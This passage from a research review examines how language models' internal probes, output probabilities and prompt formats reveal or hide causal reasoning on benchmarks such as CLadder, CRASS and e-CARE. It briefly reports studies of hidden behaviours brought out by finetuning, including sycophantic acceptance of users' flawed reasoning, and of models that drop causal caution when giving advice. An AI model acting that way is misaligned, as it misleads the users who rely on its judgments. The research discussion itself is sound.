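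The same flaw affects the chain-of-thought results. On the "real cause" question, Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 11% of the items without reasoning and to 79% when given worked examples of reasoning. Taking the most common answer over several chains of thought gave 83%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding figures were 10%, 74% and 69%. Because Yes was always correct, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from following the story and how much from a greater tendency to answer Yes. Ding and Zhang attribute the improvement to a general rule that the worked examples supplied.

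In another test, they turned the model's own correct choice of arrow into a sentence, added it to the prompt and asked the "real cause" question again. Qwen2.5-7B still answered Yes to only 11% of the items. The word "real" may invite an answer about the actual world, in which smoking does not prevent cancer. No would then be a reasonable reply rather than a failure to state what the model had just chosen.

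### A misplaced threshold

Ding and Zhang found that the wrong answers were often confident. Qwen2.5-7B put more than 97% of its probability on either Yes or No for 41% of the items, and it gave Yes an average probability of 0.20. They interpreted this as common sense overriding the story, but in their own results for the plain causal question, the untuned version of Qwen2.5-7B usually said No even when the story and common sense both supported Yes. It was right on 39% of the commonsense items and 31% of the anti-commonsense ones.

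The bias also changed direction with the wording. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 70% of CLadder's own questions, but mostly No when asked directly whether one thing causes another. We would expect this if the model's scores contained information about the answer but the threshold between Yes and No was in the wrong place.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that a model can represent the right answer and state the wrong one in tests of logic. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered Yes every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Even without a probe, the model's score for Yes minus its score for No separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions,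 but it was far above zero for both kinds, and the model would answer No only if it fell below zero.

Subtracting a single fitted number from the scores raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% on types of argument not used in the fitting. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to about the same level, mostly by lowering all the scores, and the ranking of the conclusions changed little. In Qwen3-4B, the output scores were almost as informative as the probe (0.979 against 0.989). For these tasks, most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already present in the output probabilities.

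Ding and Zhang's appendix contains a hint of the same thing. They tried Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a threshold to the model's Yes-minus-No score. They dismiss the resulting rise in Yes answers as an artefact, because a single threshold of about −6 separated the calibration examples perfectly. But if one threshold can separate the questions whose correct answer is Yes from those whose correct answer is No, the output score contains the answer. The calibration set may have been too small or too uniform for this to mean much. Ding and Zhang say they are releasing the probabilities for each item, so anyone could calculate the AUROC of the output scores and compare it with the probe's.

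A shifted threshold can't explain every failure. Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer with arbitrary letters, and under one ordering its scores ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards (AUROC 0.03). Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking. The model had apparently evaluated the arguments but attached the letters to the wrong verdicts.

### Same evidence, another causal question

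*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that models represent causal information that their answer scores don't show. Kong and Li wrote pairs of prompts that contain identical evidence and differ only in the causal question. In one pair, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a programme began. This supports comparing the groups' later sixth-grade results but doesn't bear on comparing their ninth-grade results. A model has to label the evidence as favouring the claim, challenging it, leaving it unresolved or addressing a different question.

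Kong and Li counted a pair as solved only if both labels were right. A method that judges by the tone of the evidence can't solve any pair, because both prompts contain the same evidence. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 49 pairs.

| Method | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 21 |
| Trained classifier on the scores of the four answer options | 8 |
| The model's highest-scoring option | 4 |
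| Best classifier trained on the text alone | 4 |

The second row matters most for the threshold explanation because a trained classifier can correct any constant preference among the four options, yet it still solved far fewer pairs than the probe. The probe also solved 21 pairs when its training examples came only from other kinds of evidence. Probes on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B solved 21 and 18 pairs.

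Here the probe and the answer scores test the same question, so the comparison supports Ding and Zhang's general claim better than their main result does, but the effect is much smaller. The probe failed on more than half the pairs, and Kong and Li did not edit the hidden states to test whether the model uses what the probe found. The prompts also included no worked examples, so a better prompt might have produced more correct answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) also reports a modest gap, between probes and models' judgments of whether a proposed answer to a planning problem is valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average and the models 50%. On some of the harder tasks the probes were right only about 58% of the time, so for many of the models' wrong answers there, the probe was wrong too.

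### Models that reason first

Ding and Zhang tested models of up to 72 billion parameters that had to answer immediately. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* reports that current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. Even with a perfect probe, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly can have a gap of at most 0.1 on them. Shortcuts may inflate these scores, but a gap of 0.5 isn't possible at that accuracy.

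But reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model acts on everything a probe can find. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. Linear probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five cases they tried, including Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on. But the same probes could barely predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and the error was about equally detectable in the hidden states whether or not the model recovered from it. Ding and Zhang's probe was right on nearly every item, so it can't predict which items the model will get wrong either.

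Larger models can also state causal judgments badly for reasons other than ignorance. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 55 points below the older GPT-4-Turbo on the third level of its causal test, mainly because it would not commit to an answer. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, rejected 60% of the valid links at the first level. A correction method that needed no retraining improved the scores, which suggests that much of the failure came from how the models answered under pressure. The study infers this from the models' replies alone, and a model could fail to commit whether or not its hidden states contained the right answer.

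## When renaming the variables changes the answer, is the information lost?

Whether renaming the variables loses information depends on the question. Replacing "husband" and "alarm" with placeholders in a CLadder question removes nothing that the calculation requires. Other causal tests depend on what the words mean, so renaming can remove the evidence needed to answer them. Models become less accurate in both cases. Nobody has yet shown that models represent the right answers to renamed CLadder questions but fail to state them.

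### Placeholders for names

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the names of variables in causal questions with placeholders such as X1 and X2. In the alarm question, a husband who sets the alarm becomes an X2 that sets the X3, and the question is whether a "ringing X3" is less likely than a "silent X3". The causal graph, the numbers and the correct answer (No) stay the same. The *lexical gap* is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the renamed ones.

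Yu and Zhou report results for fourteen models, though they mention nine in their abstract. Five of the fourteen have 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and the other nine have 70 billion or more. All had to answer without reasoning first. Besides CLadder, Yu and Zhou used CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened otherwise, and e-CARE, in which models choose the more plausible of two causes or effects.

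| Test | Smaller models, original | Smaller models, renamed | Larger models, original | Larger models, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventional questions | 61.8% | 54.2% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% | 47.8% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% | 57.2% | 81.1% | 63.0% |

The averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which chose the same option every time.

Renaming the variables lowered the smaller models' CLadder scores by 7.6 points on interventional questions and 2.7 on counterfactual ones, but didn't lower them on questions about association. The drop was largest in stories about familiar causes, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1). Scores didn't drop on CLadder's nonsense items, whose variables already have invented names. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models rely on memorised associations between names. They also argue that renaming can't simply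 make every question harder, because it didn't affect scores on the association questions.

But the models got only 50.8% of the association questions right before renaming. On the nonsense items, two of the five smaller models gave almost the same answer every time and the other three scored near chance. A model that is already guessing can't get much less accurate when questions get harder, so neither result rules out a general increase in difficulty. The differences between stories are better evidence for their conclusion.

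Prompting did not remove the gap. A prompt that made the smaller models write out the causal graph and the intervention cut the average gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but accuracy on the renamed questions also fell, from 55.6% to 53.4%. Five worked examples cut the gap to 1.4 points, mostly by lowering accuracy on the original questions. Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, getting 72.2% of the renamed questions right with examples. A third prompt asked for four steps of causal reasoning, and 48% of the replies contained no readable answer, perhaps because the models could write only 256 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, had smaller gaps than the average large model on all three tests, at 3.2, 15.7 and 15.1 points.

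### When the names are the evidence

Yu and Zhou argue that a loss of accuracy after renaming can't come from a change in the causal problem. This is doubtful for CRASS and e-CARE, because those tests don't specify their causal models and the renaming replaces every noun. In one e-CARE item (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022), Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it on a fire. The correct effect is that his fingers immediately feel burnt, because copper conducts heat well, and the wrong one is that the block stays the same. After renaming, X1 holds an X2 X3 by X4 and heats it on X5. The words "heats" and "burnt" still favour the right answer, but nobody can tell whether X2 conducts heat.

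If renaming removes evidence, replacing more nouns should turn more right answers wrong. On e-CARE, an average of 21% of models went from right to wrong on items with at most two replaced nouns, compared with 37% on items with eight or more.

The CLadder versions have smaller flaws. "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", but the sentences giving the probabilities still mention people who "drink coffee". The model has to infer that X2 means drinking. Yu and Zhou acknowledge such phrases but argue that they can't explain most of the gap, because the gap varies with question type and story.

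Relying on names isn't always a mistake. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, asked five recent large models to predict values in tables of scientific data. Meaningful names raised the median R² (1 is a perfect prediction) by 0.34 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of the benefit. The models sensibly used what they knew about the variables when data were scarce, but on CLadder the names should make no difference.

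### Lost information or misaligned read-out

*Vernier* (Yu, 2026) compares two explanations of the lexical gap. One is lost information, meaning that the model no longer has the content it needs without the names. The other is misaligned read-out, meaning that the content is still in the hidden states, but the model doesn't turn it into an answer in the same way when the names are missing.

Yu tests whether the information is lost or the read-out is misaligned by training the model on both the original and renamed versions of each question. If the information is lost, training can close the accuracy gap between the versions only by teaching the model a shortcut or making it worse on the originals. If the read-out is misaligned, accuracy on the renamed questions should rise without falling on the originals. The two versions should also produce more similar hidden states, from which a probe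 can still recover the content of the story.

The training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's attention layers. For a question q, its renamed version T(q) and the correct answer y, the loss is

L = −log p(y | q) − log p(y | T(q)) + ½[KL(p_q ‖ p_T(q)) + KL(p_T(q) ‖ p_q)],

where p_q and p_T(q) are the model's probabilities for Yes and No on the two versions. The first two terms reward correct answers and the last penalises disagreement between the versions. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on the original and 0.5 on the renamed question. The first two terms are 0.22 and 0.69, and the last is 0.21. Agreement on a wrong answer would remove the last term but make the first two larger.

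Yu trained the adapters on 1,500 commonsense CLadder questions and tested them on 200 others.

| Model | Original, before → after | Renamed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% → 86.8% | 54.5% → 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% → 95.5% | 58.0% → 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% → 94.5% | 51.5% → 94.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 58.5% → 55.0% | 54.0% → 55.0% |

In the first three models, the gap closed and accuracy rose on both versions, as the second explanation predicts. However, the gap may have been small to begin with. In a larger test of 1,000 questions, four untrained models had gaps of only 1.0 to 2.2 points, none clearly different from zero. Training raised the two Qwen models' accuracy by about 30 points on both versions of a similar set. They had been close to guessing before, so training mostly taught them the task, and it is hard to tell from the result why renaming had lowered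 their accuracy by a point or two.

A third possibility is that the prompt contains everything needed but the model hasn't worked out the answer. The alarm question requires two multiplications and an addition, and a model that has to answer immediately may never complete them. In that case, no information from the prompt would be lost, but the hidden states would not contain a correct answer to read out.

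### Before and after the update

Yu used a linear probe to test whether the content of the story survives renaming. Yu trained the probe on the final hidden states of the original prompts to identify which of twelve groups of variable names a question used, then applied it to the renamed prompts. Its accuracy on the renamed prompts rose from 48.0% before the update to 69.5% after it in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.0% to 68.0% in Qwen2.5-14B. The renamed prompts no longer contain the original names, so the probe must be detecting traces of other words, such as "ringing" and "silent" in the alarm question.

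This shows that the update didn't erase the topic. But recognising that a question is about alarms is different from working out whether one is likely to ring. A model that calculated the answer from the numbers alone could discard the topic, and under Yu's test that would be evidence against misaligned read-out. Training a probe on the correct answers to the original questions and applying it to the renamed ones in the untrained model would be more informative.

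The hidden states of the two versions also became more alike at the position where the model answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rose from 0.963 to 0.995. The average difference between the two versions' answer probabilities fell from 0.155 to 0.028, but this is weak evidence because the last term of the loss penalises this kind of difference.

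Yu tested for a causal effect by using activation patching in the untrained models. Yu copied the hidden state at the answer position from the original run into the renamed run, about 80% of the way through the layers.

| Model | Renamed accuracy, before → after patch | Original accuracy | Patched answer matches original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% → 60.5% | 61.5% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0% → 64.5% | 65.0% | 99.5% |
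| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% → 53.0% | 54.0% | 98% |

When the copied state came instead from a question to which Qwen2.5-7B had given the opposite answer, the model gave that other question's answer 82.5% of the time. The state at this depth therefore determines the model's answer. But the patch brings in an answer the model computed with the names present. It would work just as well if the renamed run contained nothing useful, so this result can't show which explanation is right.

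At full depth, the patch made Qwen2.5-7B repeat its original answer on only 63.5% of the questions. As with Ding and Zhang's last-layer patch, copying the whole state should have carried the answer over every time, so this result also suggests a technical problem.

Finally, Yu looked for a fixed map that would turn h, the state from a renamed prompt, into the state from the original prompt. The maps had the form h + Ch + b and were fitted on 500 pairs of prompts. Adding only the average difference b changed nothing, and a typical map that included C widened Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 8.0 to 13.5 points. The best of many maps, some of them small neural networks, still left a gap of 5.0 points.

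Fixed corrections can work for other biases. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied arguments that varied in whether the conclusion was true in the real world and whether it followed from the premises. Qwen2.5-32B was 34.8 points less accurate when truth and validity conflicted, and adding a single vector to its hidden states cut this difference to 7.2 points. That bias has a constant direction because the model tends to judge arguments valid when their conclusions are true. Yu infers that the lexical gap has no such direction and that closing it requires retraining. But we would equally expect the maps to fail if the model had never worked out the answers to the renamed questions, since a fixed map can't supply them.

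### What the training taught

Training on the original questions alone, which contained no placeholders, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the renamed questions from 54.5% to 75.5%. Most of what the model learned therefore worked without the names, which is evidence that renaming the variables in CLadder doesn't remove the information needed to answer. This doesn't show that the untrained model already represented the answers, because the adapters may have learned some of the shortcuts that let a random forest predict most of CLadder's answers.

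Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, suggest a way to tell whether training has brought out something a model already had or taught it something new. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning. When they updated only 3% to 25% of an adapter's weights, models that already had the behaviour in some hidden context usually acquired it more readily than models that didn't. When they updated all the adapter's weights, the difference largely disappeared. Yu updated the whole adapter, which by this standard is enough to teach something new. An adapter a quarter of the size closed the CLadder gap equally well, but we would need to test whether an adapter that small could also teach the model a task it couldn't already do. The method may also work less well for calculation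 than for the habits that Kane and colleagues studied.

Some of Yu's results show that a gap can close for the wrong reason. In Phi-3-mini, the gap closed mainly because accuracy on the original versions fell. Gemma-2-2B improved on both versions, but its answer probabilities for the two versions moved further apart. Qwen2.5-14B had partly learned the particular placeholders. When VAR_A and VAR_B replaced X1 and X2, its gap rose from 8.5 points before training to 14.5 after.

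Results on other tests are harder to explain by shortcuts specific to CLadder. Training on CLadder alone reduced the CRASS gap from 35.0 to 23.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.4 to 16.8 in Qwen2.5-14B. Yu credits the paired versions, but R-Drop did almost as well without placeholders. R-Drop trains a model to give consistent answers when parts of the network are randomly switched off. On 200 CRASS questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 25.5 points with R-Drop and 25.0 with Vernier.

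The e-CARE gap shrank only slightly, from 20.7 to 18.7 points in the smaller model and from 23.2 to 22.4 in the larger. Even when Yu added CRASS and e-CARE questions to the training, e-CARE gaps of 16.5 and 14.0 points remained. We would expect this if many of the renamed questions had lost evidence, since a model can't learn from training which material X2 stands for.

### Renaming outside causal questions

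The lexical gap also appears on questions that aren't about causes. When Yu replaced the names of objects in logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 74% to 65%. On puzzles about coloured objects it fell from 50% to 30%, though that test had only 20 questions. A small neural network that mapped the model's internal states on renamed puzzles to its states on the originals reduced the gap on the logic puzzles from 9 points to 1, so a fixed correction can sometimes work for renaming too.

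Changing names that are already abstract seems to hurt accuracy less. *INDUCTION* (2026) reports a small test with 30 logic problems in which symbols such as P and Q became Foo and Bar. GPT-5.2's score rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, and Gemini 3's fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, a difference of two problems in each case.

The clearest evidence of what happens inside a model after renaming comes from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), which tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on planning puzzles about stacking blocks. The prompt states all the rules, so renaming "pick up" as "attack" removes nothing the model needs, but its accuracy still fell from 96% to 35%. As the model reasoned, its hidden states for the same action under different names became more similar, and this similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

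The researchers then averaged these later representations from successful solutions across the different names and added the averages to the hidden states early in other attempts. This raised accuracy by up to 10 points for some sets of names, although the average gain was smaller. Even random vectors helped when added in the early layers, perhaps by weakening the words' ordinary meanings. The prompt contained the information from the start, but the model had to build a usable representation of it while reasoning. A model that must answer a renamed CLadder question in one word has no chance to build one.

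## How much depends on the way the question is put?

Changing the request that follows a story can matter as much as renaming the variables in it. Researchers can ask a model what it expects, or they can measure how much probability it gives to different continuations of a text, and the two methods often disagree. Small models tend to look more competent when researchers measure probabilities than when they ask questions. But on problems that need a calculation, even large models can answer a question correctly and continue a similar text wrongly.

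### Asking and measuring

To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, we can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. We can also quote those words in a prompt, ask what word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words at the start of the reply. To do well on the second test, the model has to predict the verb, understand the question and report its prediction.

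The example comes from Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They compared prompting with reading the probabilities directly in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judge whether single sentences were good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best score in nearly every case. The correlation between the two measures was weaker when the task and its prompt were less like plain next-word prediction.

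Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned something about language even if it fails when asked about it. They suggest that linguists' distinction between competence and performance could apply here, with the probabilities a model gives to sentences reflecting its competence and its replies to prompts reflecting its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply to language models, because extra time doesn't help them recover from an error as it helps people. Hu and Levy answer that worked examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors.

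Their comparison on single sentences was uneven because the direct method only had to rank a good sentence above a bad one, while the questioned model had to say Yes to the good one and No to the bad one. A model that ranks them correctly but leans towards Yes would fail when questioned. The same threshold problem complicates Ding and Zhang's results on anti-commonsense items. When the prompt showed both sentences together, every model that had scored above chance became more accurate.

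### Demands that weigh most on small models

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed from developmental psychology the idea that a test can miss an ability if it also demands something unrelated to that ability. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name, so a test that requires speech would miss what they know.

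The researchers tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared asking a model questions with measuring its probabilities directly, and having it write an answer with having it choose between given answers. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. In the easier version, the researchers only checked which of these two answers the model assigned the higher probability. In the harder version, the model had to write the right answer itself.

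The gap between the easier and harder methods tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns and word prediction, barely significant for grammar (p = 0.046), and not significant for the puzzles. The Pythia family of models mostly showed no trend. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at ten stages of training, the easier methods also revealed abilities earlier in training.

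None of these models was trained to follow instructions, so the results may overstate how much asking a question hampers a chat model. But they make it more plausible that the answer format hampered the small models that Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues tested on causal sentences.

### Direct measures can mislead too

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether small models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good", as listeners often do. The direct method usually did worse than asking the models, and the two methods' results correlated only weakly, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25.

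Both methods in this comparison have a flaw. The direct method compared the probability of "The movie is not excellent" with that of "The movie is excellent". Every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, so the "not" biased the method against the expected answer. When the models had to choose between two numbered sentences, the expected one was always number 1, so a preference for that number would have raised their scores. The study therefore shows that a direct measure can easily go wrong when the continuations don't match, but it doesn't refute Hu and Levy, whose "arrow" and "interview" sentences differ in a single word.

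The probabilities also depend on the prompt. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about animals, then recalculated each token's probability in the same poems after different prompts. Rewording the request to write the poem changed these probabilities by 0.010 on average, while a request to rate the poem changed them by 0.034. With a wider set of prompts the difference was smaller, a factor of 1.8, but it appeared in all five models tested. Because a probability measured after one prompt may not hold after another, researchers need to vary the surrounding text here as well.

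### The right rate and the wrong diagnosis

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, found the opposite of Hu and Levy's pattern. The models they tested answered questions about probability well but often favoured unlikely outcomes when they continued a text. One prompt gives the rates of three conditions among hospital staff who work in a surgical ward and among those who don't, but doesn't specify which group Sam, a hospital worker, belongs to.

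| Condition | Surgical wards (18% of staff) | Other staff (82%) | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

The prompt leaves out the last column, so the model has to calculate it. Burnout comes to 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%, which makes it Sam's most likely condition.

The researchers first asked Llama-3.3-70B, in a multiple-choice question, how likely Sam was to suffer from anxiety. The model gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. They then put the same figures into a dialogue and wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the words "most likely to suffer from". The model gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08% as the continuation. It then calculated all three rates correctly, including 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was the most common.

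The two tasks are less alike than the paper suggests. The question asks for one rate, but the dialogue requires the model to work out three rates and compare them before it writes its next word. The model can also answer the question without calculating anything. The options were 11%, 10%, 63%, 13% and 72%. The correct answer is an average of 10% and 13%, so it must lie between them, and 11% is the only option that does. The paper's other printed example has the same weakness. A fairer test would use both formats to ask which condition is most likely.

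Mondal and colleagues also contrast the model's 99% for "anxiety" with the condition's true rate of about 11%. But the model's error was choosing the wrong condition. The sentence is meant to be completed with the most likely one, so putting 99% on "burnout" would have been right. The case best shows that a model can make a wrong diagnosis and stick to it after writing down the numbers that refute it.

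The paper tests ten open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on about 1,300 scenarios. With a single set of coin flips, the models almost always answered the question correctly and usually gave the most likely result the highest probability. When the text also mentioned an earlier set of flips, most models still answered the question well, but their continuations became much less accurate. When partial information about dice left only one possible result, every model continued correctly, but when it left several, the models often favoured an unlikely one. In the medical scenarios, they rarely favoured the most likely condition.

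The models also assigned unequal probabilities to outcomes that the text described as equally likely. When a person in the text chose at random between two options, the models gave the option called A a probability of 0.72 to 0.99. With six options, where the correct probability is 0.17, they gave A between 0.24 and 0.79.

These last figures may not be mistakes about chance. A continuation is a prediction of text, and people who invent an example of a random choice may well write A more often than F. Mondal and colleagues could reply that a model produces its text from these probabilities, so the bias affects what people read, whatever its origin. The measure is therefore a good guide to what a model will write, but a weaker guide to whether the model represents the odds correctly.

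### From examples to explicit answers

A model can learn a statistic, such as "20% of long-term smokers develop lung cancer", from a sentence that states it or from data that imply it, such as survey tables. Englberger and Dhami (2026), in *Unveiling Causal Calibration*, fine-tuned models on such data and tested whether their answers to explicit questions changed. They also gave models both kinds of information in a single prompt. Their results suggest that larger models store the two kinds of information in some shared way, and that smaller models are less able to unify them.

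This fits Hu and Frank's finding that questions mask less of what larger models can do. It doesn't establish that the storage is shared, because a model could store the data separately and work out the statistic only when asked. Altering the hidden states that carry the data and checking whether the explicit answers also change would help distinguish these possibilities.

Size also helps with some kinds of training text more than others. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) reports that, after fine-tuning, Llama 2 could infer causal relations from statements about time and place but not from counterfactual statements. Increasing the model from 7 to 70 billion parameters helped it recognise when a counterfactual ruled out a cause, but even the largest model did no better than guessing when the counterfactual implied one. This failure is striking because a counterfactual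 is much better evidence of causation than the order of events.

### Verbs that suggest a cause

Some verbs suggest who caused an event. People tend to look for the cause in John if John infuriated Bill, but in Bill if John praised Bill. Psychologists call this implicit causality and have measured it in people for decades, so models' answers can be compared with human ones.

If a sentence names a man and a woman, we can measure the bias without asking the model a question. After "John praised Mary because", the probabilities of "he" and "she" show which person the model's explanation is more likely to be about. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (2022) used sentence completion and also examined the subject's gender and the verb's frequency, both of which could affect the result for reasons unrelated to causes. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT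 and another chat model, Vicuna, responded differently to verbs such as "scare" and "fear", as people do.

But the bias is a habit of language, and it can conflict with the cause given in a text. *John praised Mary because he?* (2021) tested models on passages that named a cause explicitly. When that cause conflicted with the verb's usual bias, the bias interfered with the models most sensitive to it. People also take longer to work out who the pronoun refers to in such passages. Habit can therefore outweigh the text in a measure based on continuations, as it can in a stated answer about the world in which smoking prevents cancer.

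*Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng et al., 2025) compared four models with people on 271 verbs. Half of the items ended after a sentence such as "John infuriated Bill", and the rest continued with "He". The measure was how often the continuation, or the pronoun when there was one, referred to the subject, John. People chose the subject more often after "infuriated" than after "praised", and more often when they saw "He", because pronouns usually refer to subjects. The table compares people with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was asked, Yes or No, whether the subject came next.

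| Difference in choices of the subject | People | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Infuriated" verbs minus "praised" verbs, no pronoun | 47.2 points | 19.4 points |
| "Infuriated" verbs minus "praised" verbs, after "He" | 28.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Increase caused by "He", "infuriated" verbs | 16.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Increase caused by "He", "praised" verbs | 35.2 points | 31.0 points |

In the study's closest match with people, the model matched their use of the pronoun fairly well but was much less influenced by the verb. Without a pronoun, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the reverse of the human verb effect under some prompts. Qwen showed a verb effect under only one of the four prompts, and only after "He".

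Lam and colleagues contrast their results with Hu and Levy's, because reading the probability of "Yes" was never the method that best matched human responses. But that method still involves asking the model a question. Lam and colleagues couldn't use the probability of "he" because both characters were men. Having the models continue the story, the task the human participants had done, gave the least human-like results, perhaps because instruction training had made the models' continuations less varied.

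### Caution on request

The role a prompt gives a model can change whether the model mentions causal doubts at all. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* used six business scenarios in which the evidence was too weak to support a causal claim. In one, firms that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they may have differed from other firms in size and industry. Half of the prompts asked for an academic examination of the figures and half for management advice, and each model gave 60 responses to each kind of prompt. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem such as a confounder or reverse causation.

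| Model | Academic prompt | Advisory prompt | Advisory prompt, after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a separate run, in which the researcher then asked the models to reconsider the advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". The models identified the problems without further help, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of their earlier failures to mention them.

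The academic prompt, however, contained almost the same phrase. Unlike the advisory prompt, it asked for exactly what the scoring rewarded, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of mentioning causes. One advisory scenario asked how the firm should judge another company's experience, and three of the four models were cautious in all ten responses. In the other five scenarios, which asked for a plan or a justification, only one of the 200 responses was cautious.

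Some of the other responses expressed a vague reservation, which scored 1 on the four-point scale, rather than making a plain causal claim, which scored 0. The average scores imply that roughly 70% to 90% of Claude Opus's other responses contained a vague reservation, compared with about a third of Gemini's. Another instance of Claude Opus scored the responses, but it agreed with the author on 90% of the 50 he checked.

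### Taking a Yes apart

Even the answer word can pull a model one way. Huang measured this in ten frontier models on 20 moral dilemmas, with a method that would also suit causal questions. Suppose we ask a model whether it approves of an action and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that it endorses the action when Yes means endorsement, and p₋ the same probability when No does. Then

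z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

separate the model's view of the action (z) from the pull of the wording (b). If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3, then z is 0.2 and b is 0.6. The model slightly favours the action, but it says Yes to both questions most of the time.

Huang then varied the order of the options to split b further. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91, made up of a −0.70 bias towards the word No and a −0.21 bias towards whichever option came last. For GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting, b was −0.08, suggesting almost no bias. But when the options were the letters A and B, the model favoured whichever letter stood for agreement by 0.42, and an ordinary check that only reverses the question would have missed this.

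The wording had the most influence on dilemmas where a model's separate numerical ratings showed little preference between the options. If the same is true of causal questions, the format will matter most for models that are nearly guessing, as many of those tested on CLadder were, and much less for models that strongly favor one answer.

When the models wrote their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the responses committed to one course of action. Judges from two model families agreed on how to classify 99.3% of the responses they both scored. The decisions also correlated closely with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). This shows the models were consistent, but moral dilemmas have no answer key to check their decisions against.

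### Choosing a measure

Continuation probabilities are better than explicit questions for testing whether a small model has learned a regularity of language, as long as the alternatives match in length and wording. They are a poor test of calculation, because the model may have to finish all the work before its next word. An explicit question tests calculation more fairly if the options don't give the answer away and the model has room to work through the problem. To predict what a model will tell a manager or a patient, researchers have to test it on the kinds of requests those people make, since its answers in an exam may not carry over. The choices a model makes when it acts are another implicit measure, but acting also places its own demands on the model.

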